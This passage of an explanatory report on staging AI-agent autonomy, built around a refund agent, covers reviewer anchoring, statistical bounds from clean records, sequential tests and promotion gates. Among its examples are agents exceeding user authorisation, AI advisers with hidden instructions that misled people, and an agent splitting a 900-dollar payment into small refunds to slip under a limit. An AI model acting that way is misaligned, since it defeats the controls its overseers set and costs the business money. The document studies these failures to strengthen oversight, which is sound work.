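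Other companies have made similar changes. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can pass the final approval to a separate reviewing agent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to review actions. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

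If routine approvals catch so little, they are poor evidence that an agent is safe. Replacing them with a classifier doesn't solve the measurement problem, because the number of actions it blocks still depends on both how often the agent errs and how many of those errors the classifier catches. A 4% block rate could mean that the agent rarely errs, or that it errs often and the classifier misses most of the errors. Cursor's developers had to write test cases for the worst actions because normal use contained too few of them.

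Anthropic's March tests included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the test excludes errors that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

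In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A careless approval can therefore do harm beyond the action it was meant for. The retailer should make each approval valid for one draft only, so that approving one 400-dollar refund doesn't authorise the next.

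### Anchoring on the draft

Even a reviewer who reads a draft carefully can be influenced by it. This effect, called anchoring, matters most when more than one answer is reasonable. For example, the policy may allow a goodwill payment of either 20 or 40 dollars to a customer whose parcel came late. If the agent drafts 40 and the employee approves it, we don't know what the employee would have offered without seeing the draft.

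In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists in causal inference analyse a data set with a coding agent and recommend whether a farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

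Most of them remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking reviewers whether the agent influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent preferred it, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

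Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. The agent may also have helped with the rest of the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. A retailer could therefore get better decisions from employees working with an agent while learning almost nothing about whether the employees independently agree with it.

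Reviewers' opinions of the agent are also weak evidence that it can be trusted. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people took advice from AI systems, some of which had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Advice from those systems raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants still called one of the two misleading advisers helpful, and 78.9% called the other helpful.

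### Getting better evidence from reviewers

In the shadow month, staff who couldn't see the agent's choice disagreed with it on 5% of requests. If reviewers who see the agent's draft change only 1.2%, either the agent has improved or reviewers are anchoring on the draft. To measure anchoring, the retailer can have a second employee decide a random sample of requests without seeing the draft. If these blind decisions again differ from the agent's on 5% of 500 requests, reviewers are approving many drafts that a colleague working alone would have decided differently, though adjudicators still have to determine who was right.

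A less expensive option is to ask the reviewer for a decision before showing the draft, much like the anchoring trial paper's suggestion that an agent ask for its user's view. This takes nearly as much staff time as having no agent, so it probably makes sense only for a sample or for expensive cases.

Review times can expose approvals given without checking. If checking a missing-parcel claim means opening the courier's photo, an employee who approves it after three seconds didn't check. A long review proves less because the employee may have been on the phone, so the retailer should also log whether they opened the photo. It should also plan for the time reviews take. At two minutes each, 10,000 drafts a month take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. That time can grow quickly as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues,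 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half of their work week to read everything their agents produce.

The retailer can also send a random sample of approved drafts to independent reviewers who don't know that a colleague has approved them. If 2.8% of drafts go out wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 14 wrong ones, giving a confidence interval of about 1.7% to 4.6%. That is narrower than the 1.3% to 6% from 30 planted errors, and it is based on the agent's real mistakes.

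Independent reviewers miss errors too, and a second check adds little if it is weak or misses the same errors as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The retailer should give its independent reviewers more time and better access to records than it gives the employees who approve drafts, and it should plant some errors in the reviewers' sample as well.

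### Measured outcomes at Google's data centres

Propose-only operation can produce much stronger evidence when the operator measures what happens after an approval. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the cooling directly.

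Recommendations are easier to check in cooling than in most office work because thousands of sensors record what each change does. If an operator approved a useless recommendation out of habit, the approval wouldn't lower energy use. Operators could also see whether unfamiliar recommendations worked, and they adopted one of them, spreading the load across more equipment rather than less, as a new practice. The evidence also came from a closed loop, at least for the recommendations that operators followed.

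The operators asked for the system to control cooling directly because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Google still didn't treat the recommendation stage as sufficient proof. It confined the new system to a narrower range of operation, had the local control software check each action against its own safety limits, and let operators take back control at any time. Under direct control, the measured improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months as the system learned from more data.

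That comparison is with the data centres' own past performance, so other changes over the period may explain part of the gain. An average energy saving also wouldn't reveal a rare action that risked overheating the servers, which is why the safety limits were necessary. But unlike an approval rate, the saving doesn't depend on how carefully the operators read the recommendations.

The retailer can measure some outcomes too, such as disputed charges, complaints and second messages about the same parcel. These will reveal many of the honest claims the agent wrongly refused, but not most of the false claims it paid, because a customer wrongly sent 60 dollars has no reason to complain. Someone still has to open the courier's photo to find those.

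## How much clean operation justifies more freedom?

Suppose the retailer's independent reviewers have checked 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions and found no severe errors. An agent that makes a severe error in one of every 1,000 decisions on average would still have a 37% chance of producing the same record, so the record doesn't show that the agent never makes severe errors.

### What a clean record rules out

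If each case has the same probability p of a severe error, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 clean cases the limit is 0.3%, so the record is still compatible with 30 severe errors in a month of 10,000 requests.

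If the reviewers find one or two severe errors, the limit is the value of p at which they would have a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer.

| Severe errors found | 95% upper limit | Limit after 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 63,000 |

To show that severe errors occur in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, the retailer would need to review every request for three months and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours of staff time.

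The true rate may be far below the upper limit, so a forecast also requires some opinion about the rate before the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive a forecast for someone with no prior opinion. After a period t₀ without a failure, the chance of no failure in a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). By this formula, an agent that has handled 1,000 refunds without a severe error has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

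### Why 1,000 cases may count for fewer

Cases often resemble one another. If 600 of the 1,000 requests concern one delayed shipment of kettles, the agent has effectively answered one question 600 times. If we count them as one case, the sample shrinks to 401 and the limit rises to about 0.75%.

Failures can also come in clusters, for example when a database fault affects every request for an hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much reliability an assessor should claim when unsure whether cases are independent. In some of their scenarios, a spotless record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long spotless run could also come from a system whose failures cluster and which hasn't reached its first cluster yet.

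If reviewers notice only a share s of severe errors, the limit rises to 3/(ns). If they notice 30%, as in the planted-error example, 1,000 apparently clean cases leave a limit of 1%, or 100 severe errors a month. The log should also record what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that when a log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even claims meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

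A bound on the agent's error rate can stop holding if dangerous inputs become more common. Suppose a certain forged receipt always fools the agent and appears in 1 in 5,000 requests. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. The bound is still correct, since the receipt causes errors in only 0.02% of requests. But if word spreads and the receipt appears in 1 in 50 requests, the agent will make 200 severe errors a month. The formula doesn't account for this kind of change.

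### Checking until the gate opens

The 95% also depends on the retailer choosing the sample size in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when people look at the data to decide when to stop. A common kind of gate uses the data this way. For example, the agent may move up after 1,000 clean cases in a row, and the count returns to zero after each severe error.

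An agent with a true severe error rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of getting through its first 1,000 cases without a severe error. But if the count restarts after each severe error, the agent will reach 1,000 clean cases in a row after about 6,400 cases on average, and it has an 81% chance of doing so within a month of 10,000 requests. Given enough time, any agent with a severe error rate below 100% will pass this gate.

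Restarting the count is more reasonable if engineers have fixed the agent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence only for the software version tested. But engineers who change the agent after every error are trying many versions until one passes, and that one may pass by chance, a familiar problem in automated trading.

Sequential tests let the retailer look after every case without losing the guarantee. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the severe error rate is below 0.3%. The gambler's balance after c clean cases and k severe errors might be

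$$W=\left(\frac{0.9995}{0.997}\right)^{c}\times\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^{k}$$

Each clean case raises the balance by about 0.25%, and each severe error divides it by six. On average, the balance stays level if the true rate of severe errors is exactly 0.3% and shrinks if the rate is higher. In both cases, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so the gate can open as soon as the balance reaches that amount. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property, and its guarantee also holds when the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results.

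Under this rule, the gate opens after about 1,200 clean cases if there are no errors, compared with 1,000 for the fixed sample. Each severe error adds about 715 cases. The extra cases seem a small burden in exchange for being able to check the results at any time. But the rule is slow for agents that are only somewhat better than required. An agent with a true severe error rate of 0.1% would need about 4,200 cases on average.

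Testing can also take less time when it has to choose between two specific rates. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s to decide whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks or has dropped to 80%. If the agent still passes 90%, the test needs about 52 trials on average, 52% fewer than a fixed-size test. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the test needs about 34.

All of these tests count known kinds of error. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. They use a similar betting rule, which also lets the tester stop at any time. They tried it on about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which a model had sorted the failures into 538 categories. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the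 upper limit on the probability of an unseen kind of failure below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest claim, and the limit doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures would be.

Li and colleagues also tested a version in which an imperfect automated judge labels every session and people check a random share. This version needed correct labels for only 896 sessions, but it required running the agent on 8,943. That could be a good trade for the retailer, because staff time probably costs more than running the agent.

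### The old argument against testing alone

Stricter targets require many more clean cases. A limit of 1 failure in a million cases requires 3 million clean cases, or 25 years of refund requests. Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago because they wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that should fail in at most one in a billion 10-hour missions. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

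Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are hard to find, and removing them does little to raise the mean time to failure. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the software for a long time again.

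*Driving to Safety*, a well-known 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

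The argument applies only to very rare failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could show in 16 days that it meets Butler and Finelli's target. The refund agent is partly such a system, because it can work through 30,000 old requests overnight, although someone still has to judge the answers.

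### Using what was known before the test

An assessor usually has some opinion about an agent's error rate before seeing any cases. A Bayesian assessor expresses that opinion as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible error rates, and updates it as cases come in. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a complete one.

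Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this to RAND's problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts at only 10% confidence, the car needs 476 million miles without a death, more than RAND's 275 million.

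Their formula also works for refunds. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the severe error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad agent is most likely to escape notice. After n clean cases, the confidence is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n+0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

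This reaches 95% at about 8,300 cases.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |
| No prior used (the 3/n rule) | 30,000 |

The last row uses a different notion of confidence, so the comparison is only rough, but strong prior evidence can save the retailer months. If the evidence is weak, the retailer is no better off than under the simple rule. The method also can't establish a rate below the one the assessor started with. For example, if the retailer's prior statement is about a rate of 1 in 100,000, no amount of clean operation will prove 1 in a million.

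A single severe error can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. This happens if the assessor allows that the failure rate might be exactly zero, because the least favourable prior then puts all 90% on a perfect agent, which the error has ruled out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a smallest possible failure rate above zero, but Salako and Zhao find that each failure still requires a lot of extra testing.

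### Asking for less at each step

The retailer only needs to know that the agent will be safe for the next stage, not forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators can accept a new aircraft in the same way. Test flights can support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet, though not about the hundred million flights the type may make. If those months go well, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

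Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how many more cases a clean record can justify at each step. Their simplest version starts from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If that confidence is 50%, 1,000 clean cases support 95% confidence in only the next 200. If it is 82%, they support the same confidence in the next 1,000, and if it is 92%, in the next 5,000.

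These are numbers of cases, so an agent given more of the work gets through them faster. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a month takes five months to get through 5,000 cases, but it would take about two weeks if the retailer responded to its clean record by giving it all 10,000 monthly refunds.

Nobody should be 92% confident that a language model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence for cars on public roads either, and they treat a very low failure rate as zero over a short period. If the refund agent's rate is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 1% chance of a severe error in the next 1,000 cases, which hardly changes the result. Over 100,000 cases, there would be one severe error on average.

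### Where the prior confidence can come from

A vendor's reputation is weaker evidence than people might think. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should put the probability of success on the next attempt at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the vendor would need eight earlier agents that all met the target, and for a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would be difficult to know whether they had.

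Arguments based on a system's design are better, especially when they concern a simple part of it. Engineers can read and test the few lines of code that reject any refund above 1,000 dollars, but they can't do the same for the model. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues look for their 90% in simple safety systems that can stop the car without machine learning.

Adding a second agent to check the first proves little if both tend to fail on the same cases. If each agent fails on 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in 10,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. With that overlap, two agents that each fail on 1% of cases would both fail on about 0.95%,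 so the second would add almost nothing. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

Design arguments can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, where disasters followed costly safety assessments. Strigini (2025) shows how such doubt affects the average risk. If we are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but the rate would be 1 in 100 if we are wrong, the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000 per mission. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% doubt, so improving the original claim to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

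### Looking where severe errors can happen

The retailer can learn much more from its 1,000 reviews by choosing which requests to review. Suppose it counts an error as severe only if it involves more than $500, and 2% of requests are that large. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and the other 980 provide no evidence about severe errors.

If reviewers instead check 1,000 large requests from the last five months and find no severe errors, the limit is 0.3% of large requests. At 200 large requests a month, that is a limit of 0.6 severe errors a month, compared with 30 for the random sample. Li and colleagues' method makes this correction by weighting each case by its share of real use divided by its share of the test, which is 0.02 for large requests here.

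The weights have to be known, and for attacks they usually aren't. The retailer can plant 1,000 forged receipts and learn how often they fool the agent, but not how many fraudsters will send next month. The success rate is still useful because the retailer can multiply it by several guesses about the number of attacks and see whether it could afford the losses in each case.

The retailer can also learn from near-misses, which are more common than the harm itself. If a spending limit stops the agent from paying 900 dollars on a false claim, the retailer loses no money but learns that the agent would have made the payment. A record of losses alone would not show this. In the 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues describe near-misses as leading indicators, which suggest how safe a system will be before there are accidents to judge it by. But it is hard to know how many near-misses correspond to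 one accident. A ratio from human staff may not hold for an agent, and the agent's own ratio can't be measured until it has made severe errors.

A drop in near-misses can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of safety when human drivers take over from a self-driving car less often, partly because companies may then work on reducing takeovers instead of danger. An increase in near-misses is a good reason to hold an agent back, but a decrease is weaker evidence for giving it more freedom.

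### When is it worth dropping the review?

Whether a given limit is good enough depends on what an error costs. The expected harm in a month is

$$\text{harm}=\text{volume}\times\text{error rate}\times\text{loss per error}$$

Reviewers prevent only part of this harm because they don't catch every error. It makes sense to stop reviewing every case when the harm they prevent costs less than their time. The break-even error rate is the cost of reviewing one case divided by the product of the average loss per error and the share of that loss that reviewers prevent.

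The table applies this to three action classes, with invented but plausible figures. The third, paying suppliers' invoices, is a job the retailer might consider giving the agent later. Payments made to a fraudster's account in this class can't be recovered.

| | Refunds under 50 dollars | Refunds of about 900 dollars | Supplier payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 6,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of one review | 1 dollar | 5 dollars | 20 dollars |
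| Share of errors caught | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Loss per error | 30 dollars | 900 dollars | 200,000 dollars |
| Break-even error rate | 11% | 1.1% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Clean cases needed | 26 | 270 | 27,000 |
| Time to collect them | Under a day | Six weeks | 45 years |

The agent will make some errors on small refunds, but it doesn't need a clean record to get more freedom. If reviewers check 100 independent cases and find no more than five errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still below 11%. At the 4% error rate from the propose-only example, reviewing all these refunds would cost $6,000 a month and prevent about $2,200 of losses.

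A small grant of autonomy can start with almost no evidence, because the worst outcome is affordable. If the retailer lets the agent pay 100 refunds of under 50 dollars each without approval, it will lose less than 5,000 dollars even if every payment is wrong. Wrong refusals do even less harm than wrong payments if the customer can complain and get the money the next day. The retailer also gets evidence from real payments, which a shadow run can't provide.

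Supplier payments, by contrast, need the most evidence but produce the least, because there are only 50 a month. Collecting enough would take the retailer 45 years, and the vendor will replace the model many times in that period.

A strong argument from the system's design would change the result considerably. Suppose the retailer were 90% confident that the error rate was practically zero, and assumed the worst about the remaining 10%. After n clean payments, the expected error rate would be at most about 0.04/n, which falls below 1 in 9,000 after about 350 payments, or seven months. That 90% seems very hard to justify for a language model reading invoices that fraudsters may have written, but it would be much easier to justify for a payment system that sends money only to bank accounts a person has already verified. Without such a system, a person should keep approving these payments, however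 good the agent's record looks.

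## Which measurements should open each stage, and what should close it?

For each gate, the retailer has to set a minimum number of clean cases and decide what reviewers will measure, how much the agent may do after it moves up, what will send it back, and who may approve the move. The table below lists these decisions for the refund agent. The limits for live refunds follow from the break-even error rates of 11% for refunds under 50 dollars and 1.1% for refunds of about 900 dollars. The other thresholds are judgements, and a retailer with different losses should change them.

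| Stage | What opens it | Minimum sample | Limits on size and number | What closes it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Software blocks every payment and email in a test | 100 test calls, covering every tool that can write | No live actions | Any action reaches a live system | Head of engineering |
| Propose-only operation | Adjudicated error rate below 15% at the 95% upper limit | 500 random requests | Each approval covers one draft | Error rate above 15% in a monthly sample, or reviewers catch under half of the planted severe errors | Head of customer service |
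| Refunds under 50 dollars, sampled review | Error rate below 11% at the upper limit; same decision in all five runs on 95% of requests; no missed escalations | 300 drafts; 200 old requests, run five times each; 60 planted cases | 50 dollars each; 100 refunds in total at first, then 250 a day | Ten errors in a weekly sample of 100, or any attempt to get round a limit | Heads of customer service and finance |
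| Refunds of 500 to 1,000 dollars, sampled review | No severe errors | 300 refunds of this size | 1,000 dollars each, 10 a day | One severe error pauses the grant; a second within 300 cases ends it | Head of finance |
| Refunds under 50 dollars, later audit | Error rate still below 11%; staff stop the agent within four hours in unannounced drills | 1,200 live refunds over 12 weeks; two drills | 50 dollars each, 250 a day | Ten errors in a monthly sample of 100, or a failed drill | Head of finance |
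| Refunds above 1,000 dollars | Nothing, because of the effect ceiling | None | The agent can't pay | Does not apply | An employee signs each refund |

Refunds between 50 and 500 dollars would need their own row. The cap on the number of refunds matters as much as the cap on their size. At 250 refunds a day, an agent that paid every claim would lose at most 12,500 dollars before someone checked it the next morning. Without the daily cap, a fraudster with a list of stolen order numbers could get thousands of small claims paid overnight.

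The trigger of ten errors in a weekly sample of 100 is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. An agent whose error rate stays at 4% would set it off by chance in 0.7% of weeks, or about once in three years. If the error rate rose to 12%, it would go off in 77% of weeks, so the retailer would usually notice within two weeks.

The people who will have to explain any losses sign off on live payments. The vendor and the engineers who built the agent supply evidence but don't sign. Demotion needs no signature, so software can cut the agent's permissions automatically, even at night. Companies may be growing warier of promoting agents without human approval. In one survey, the share of firms that allowed or planned to allow changes to production systems based on automated checks alone fell from 75% to 56%. The figures don't show whether the firms had bad experiences or just looked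 more closely at their plans.

### How to game the measurements

The adjudicated severe-error rate depends on what the retailer counts as one case. Suppose the agent pays a false claim for 900 dollars as twenty refunds of 45 dollars. Each refund fits within the 50-dollar limit, and none counts as severe. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because splitting the payment is an obvious way to finish the task when the payment tool rejects 900 dollars. The retailer should therefore total the agent's payments to each customer or card over a month. It should also write down what counts as severe before reviewers start, because otherwise a manager who wants the gate to open can find reasons to call each bad case ordinary.

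Consistency is the agent's tendency to reach the same result when it handles the same request again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured it along with robustness, predictability and safety, using twelve metrics in all. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, some of which involved refunds. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task on which a share p of the runs succeed, the consistency score is

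$$C=(2p-1)^2$$

and the model's overall score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. But five failures also give a score of 1, so an agent that refuses every claim is perfectly consistent. The measure is useful only next to an error rate.

All the models had low or modest consistency in their results. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which matters for refunds because the agent should open the courier's record before it pays. Many models handled simulated tool failures well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose faster.

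The 26 customer-service tasks are a small sample, and a language model judged the violations. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The study still shows why a gate should not combine everything into one score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because a model that behaves well 99% of the time could still do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They suggest minimum scores for promotion from a pilot to production, but warn that developers can raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. For example, developers who know which 200 old requests the retailer reruns could store the answers. The retailer should draw a fresh set each time and reword some requests.

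Calibrated escalation means that the agent passes a case to a person when it is likely to be wrong. An agent that attaches a confidence level to each decision is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the decisions to which it gives 80% confidence. It also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in its right decisions than in its wrong ones. The refund agent was right on 94% of requests in shadow mode, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every decision 94% confidence, but nobody could tell from this which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks.

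Suppose the agent would get 600 of 10,000 requests wrong, and it escalates 2,000 of the 10,000. If it picked those 2,000 at random, they would include about 120 of the errors, and its error rate on the other 8,000 would still be about 6%. If it picked well and escalated 450 of the errors, its error rate on the other 8,000 would fall to 1.9%.

An agent can also reach a low error rate by escalating everything difficult, which leaves the staff with most of the work. The retailer should report the escalation rate next to the error rate and have reviewers judge which escalations were unnecessary. Rewarding a low escalation rate is more dangerous, because developers will then make the agent decide more cases alone. To guard against this, the retailer can plant cases that the policy reserves for people, such as those where a customer threatens to sue. If it plants 60 and the agent escalates them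 all, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of such cases the agent would miss.

Recovery time runs from the agent's first wrong action to the moment when staff have stopped it and reversed what they can. Suppose a courier changes the format of its delivery photos on a Friday night, and the agent starts paying every claim. If nobody notices until Monday, the agent could make 500 payments over the weekend and lose up to 25,000 dollars. A low error rate in the previous month doesn't show how long staff would take to discover such a failure. The retailer can measure recovery time with a drill, by adding test orders with a known fault to the live queue and timing the response. Staff can make the result look better by starting the clock when they notice the fault instead of at the agent's first wrong action, or by warning colleagues about the drill.

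### Published rules for promotion and demotion

Most published ladders leave out the conditions for moving between levels. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule, which they apply to each of an agent's skills separately. They divide the agent's outputs into windows, each with the same number of consecutive outputs, and promote the skill only if

$$\rho_t<\rho_{t-3},\qquad \rho_t\le\tau,\qquad q_t\ge p,\qquad H=1$$

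Here ρ is the correction rate, the share of outputs that people corrected. It must be lower in the latest window than three windows earlier, and no higher than a threshold τ. The third condition, that a share p of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, applies only if the operator has a validated score. H = 1 means that a person has approved the promotion. Demotion is easier, because software demotes a skill as soon as the correction rate exceeds a set threshold or the inputs look too unfamiliar. The skill must then meet every condition again to return.

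Under the requirement to improve, an agent with no corrections in any window can never move up, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving can also pass by luck. In windows of 100 drafts, an agent whose underlying correction rate stays at 1.2% would appear to have improved about 36% of the time. Requiring a low correction rate over a large sample would be a better test.

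When reviewers are tired and miss more errors, the correction rate can meet both conditions without any change in the agent. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planting errors, but their formula doesn't include the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The retailer could divide the correction rate by that share before comparing it with τ.

Weber and Taneja ran a small proof of concept with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, using one language model to score another's output. When the topic changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. This suggests that software can detect and correct some kinds of drift. They didn't test the promotion rule itself, so the results don't show that skills promoted under it would perform well.

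Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule that raises permission slowly and cuts it quickly. It computes a readiness score from trust, stability and risk, each between 0 and 1:

$$g=0.5\times\text{trust}+0.3\times\text{stability}-0.2\times\text{risk}$$

The range of scores has six bands, one for each permission level. To rise one level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current band three times in a row. If its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, its permission drops immediately to the level for the new score.

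The researchers ran the asymmetric rule on 100 simulated series in which the agent's condition worsened for 20 readings and then recovered. They compared it with a symmetric rule that needs three readings to move in either direction. When the decline was sudden, the asymmetric rule cut permission immediately, two readings before the symmetric one. It also began to restore permission sooner, after about 11 readings of recovery rather than 17.

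When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 readings, the asymmetric rule almost never triggered, because no single drop was large enough. The agent had more permission than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 readings, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. If the refund agent's error rate rose from 4% to 12% over eight months, an asymmetric rule could miss the whole increase. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger based on the level of the score, but they haven't tested one. The gate table includes such a trigger: ten errors in a sample lead to demotion, no matter how slowly the error rate rose.

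These results come from simulated signals, with no agent or actual permissions. The rule's weakness under slow decline comes from its design, so it should also appear in practice, but the lengths of the delays depend on the simulation.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, bases permission on individual pieces of evidence. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

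$$\text{Valid}(e,t)\wedge\text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

where X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The retailer's shadow report from March may still be a valid account of March but not apply to gift returns in December. When evidence stops applying, the claims that rest on it lose their support, and the agent's permission shrinks even if the agent hasn't changed. New or restored evidence can expand the permission again, up to a ceiling that the operator has set. The operator's policy determines how much permission each supported claim allows.

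Shajari also covers actions already queued when an agent's permissions change. The system numbers each version of the permissions and rejects an action approved under version 41 if version 42 is in force when the action is about to take effect. The refund agent needs the same protection. Without it, 200 payments approved in the morning could still go out at midnight, even if the agent was demoted at noon.

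In Shajari's scripted tests with a simulated stockbroker, the software followed its own rules, including when it reduced and restored permission. The tests don't show that these permissions would prevent harm in a live business.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

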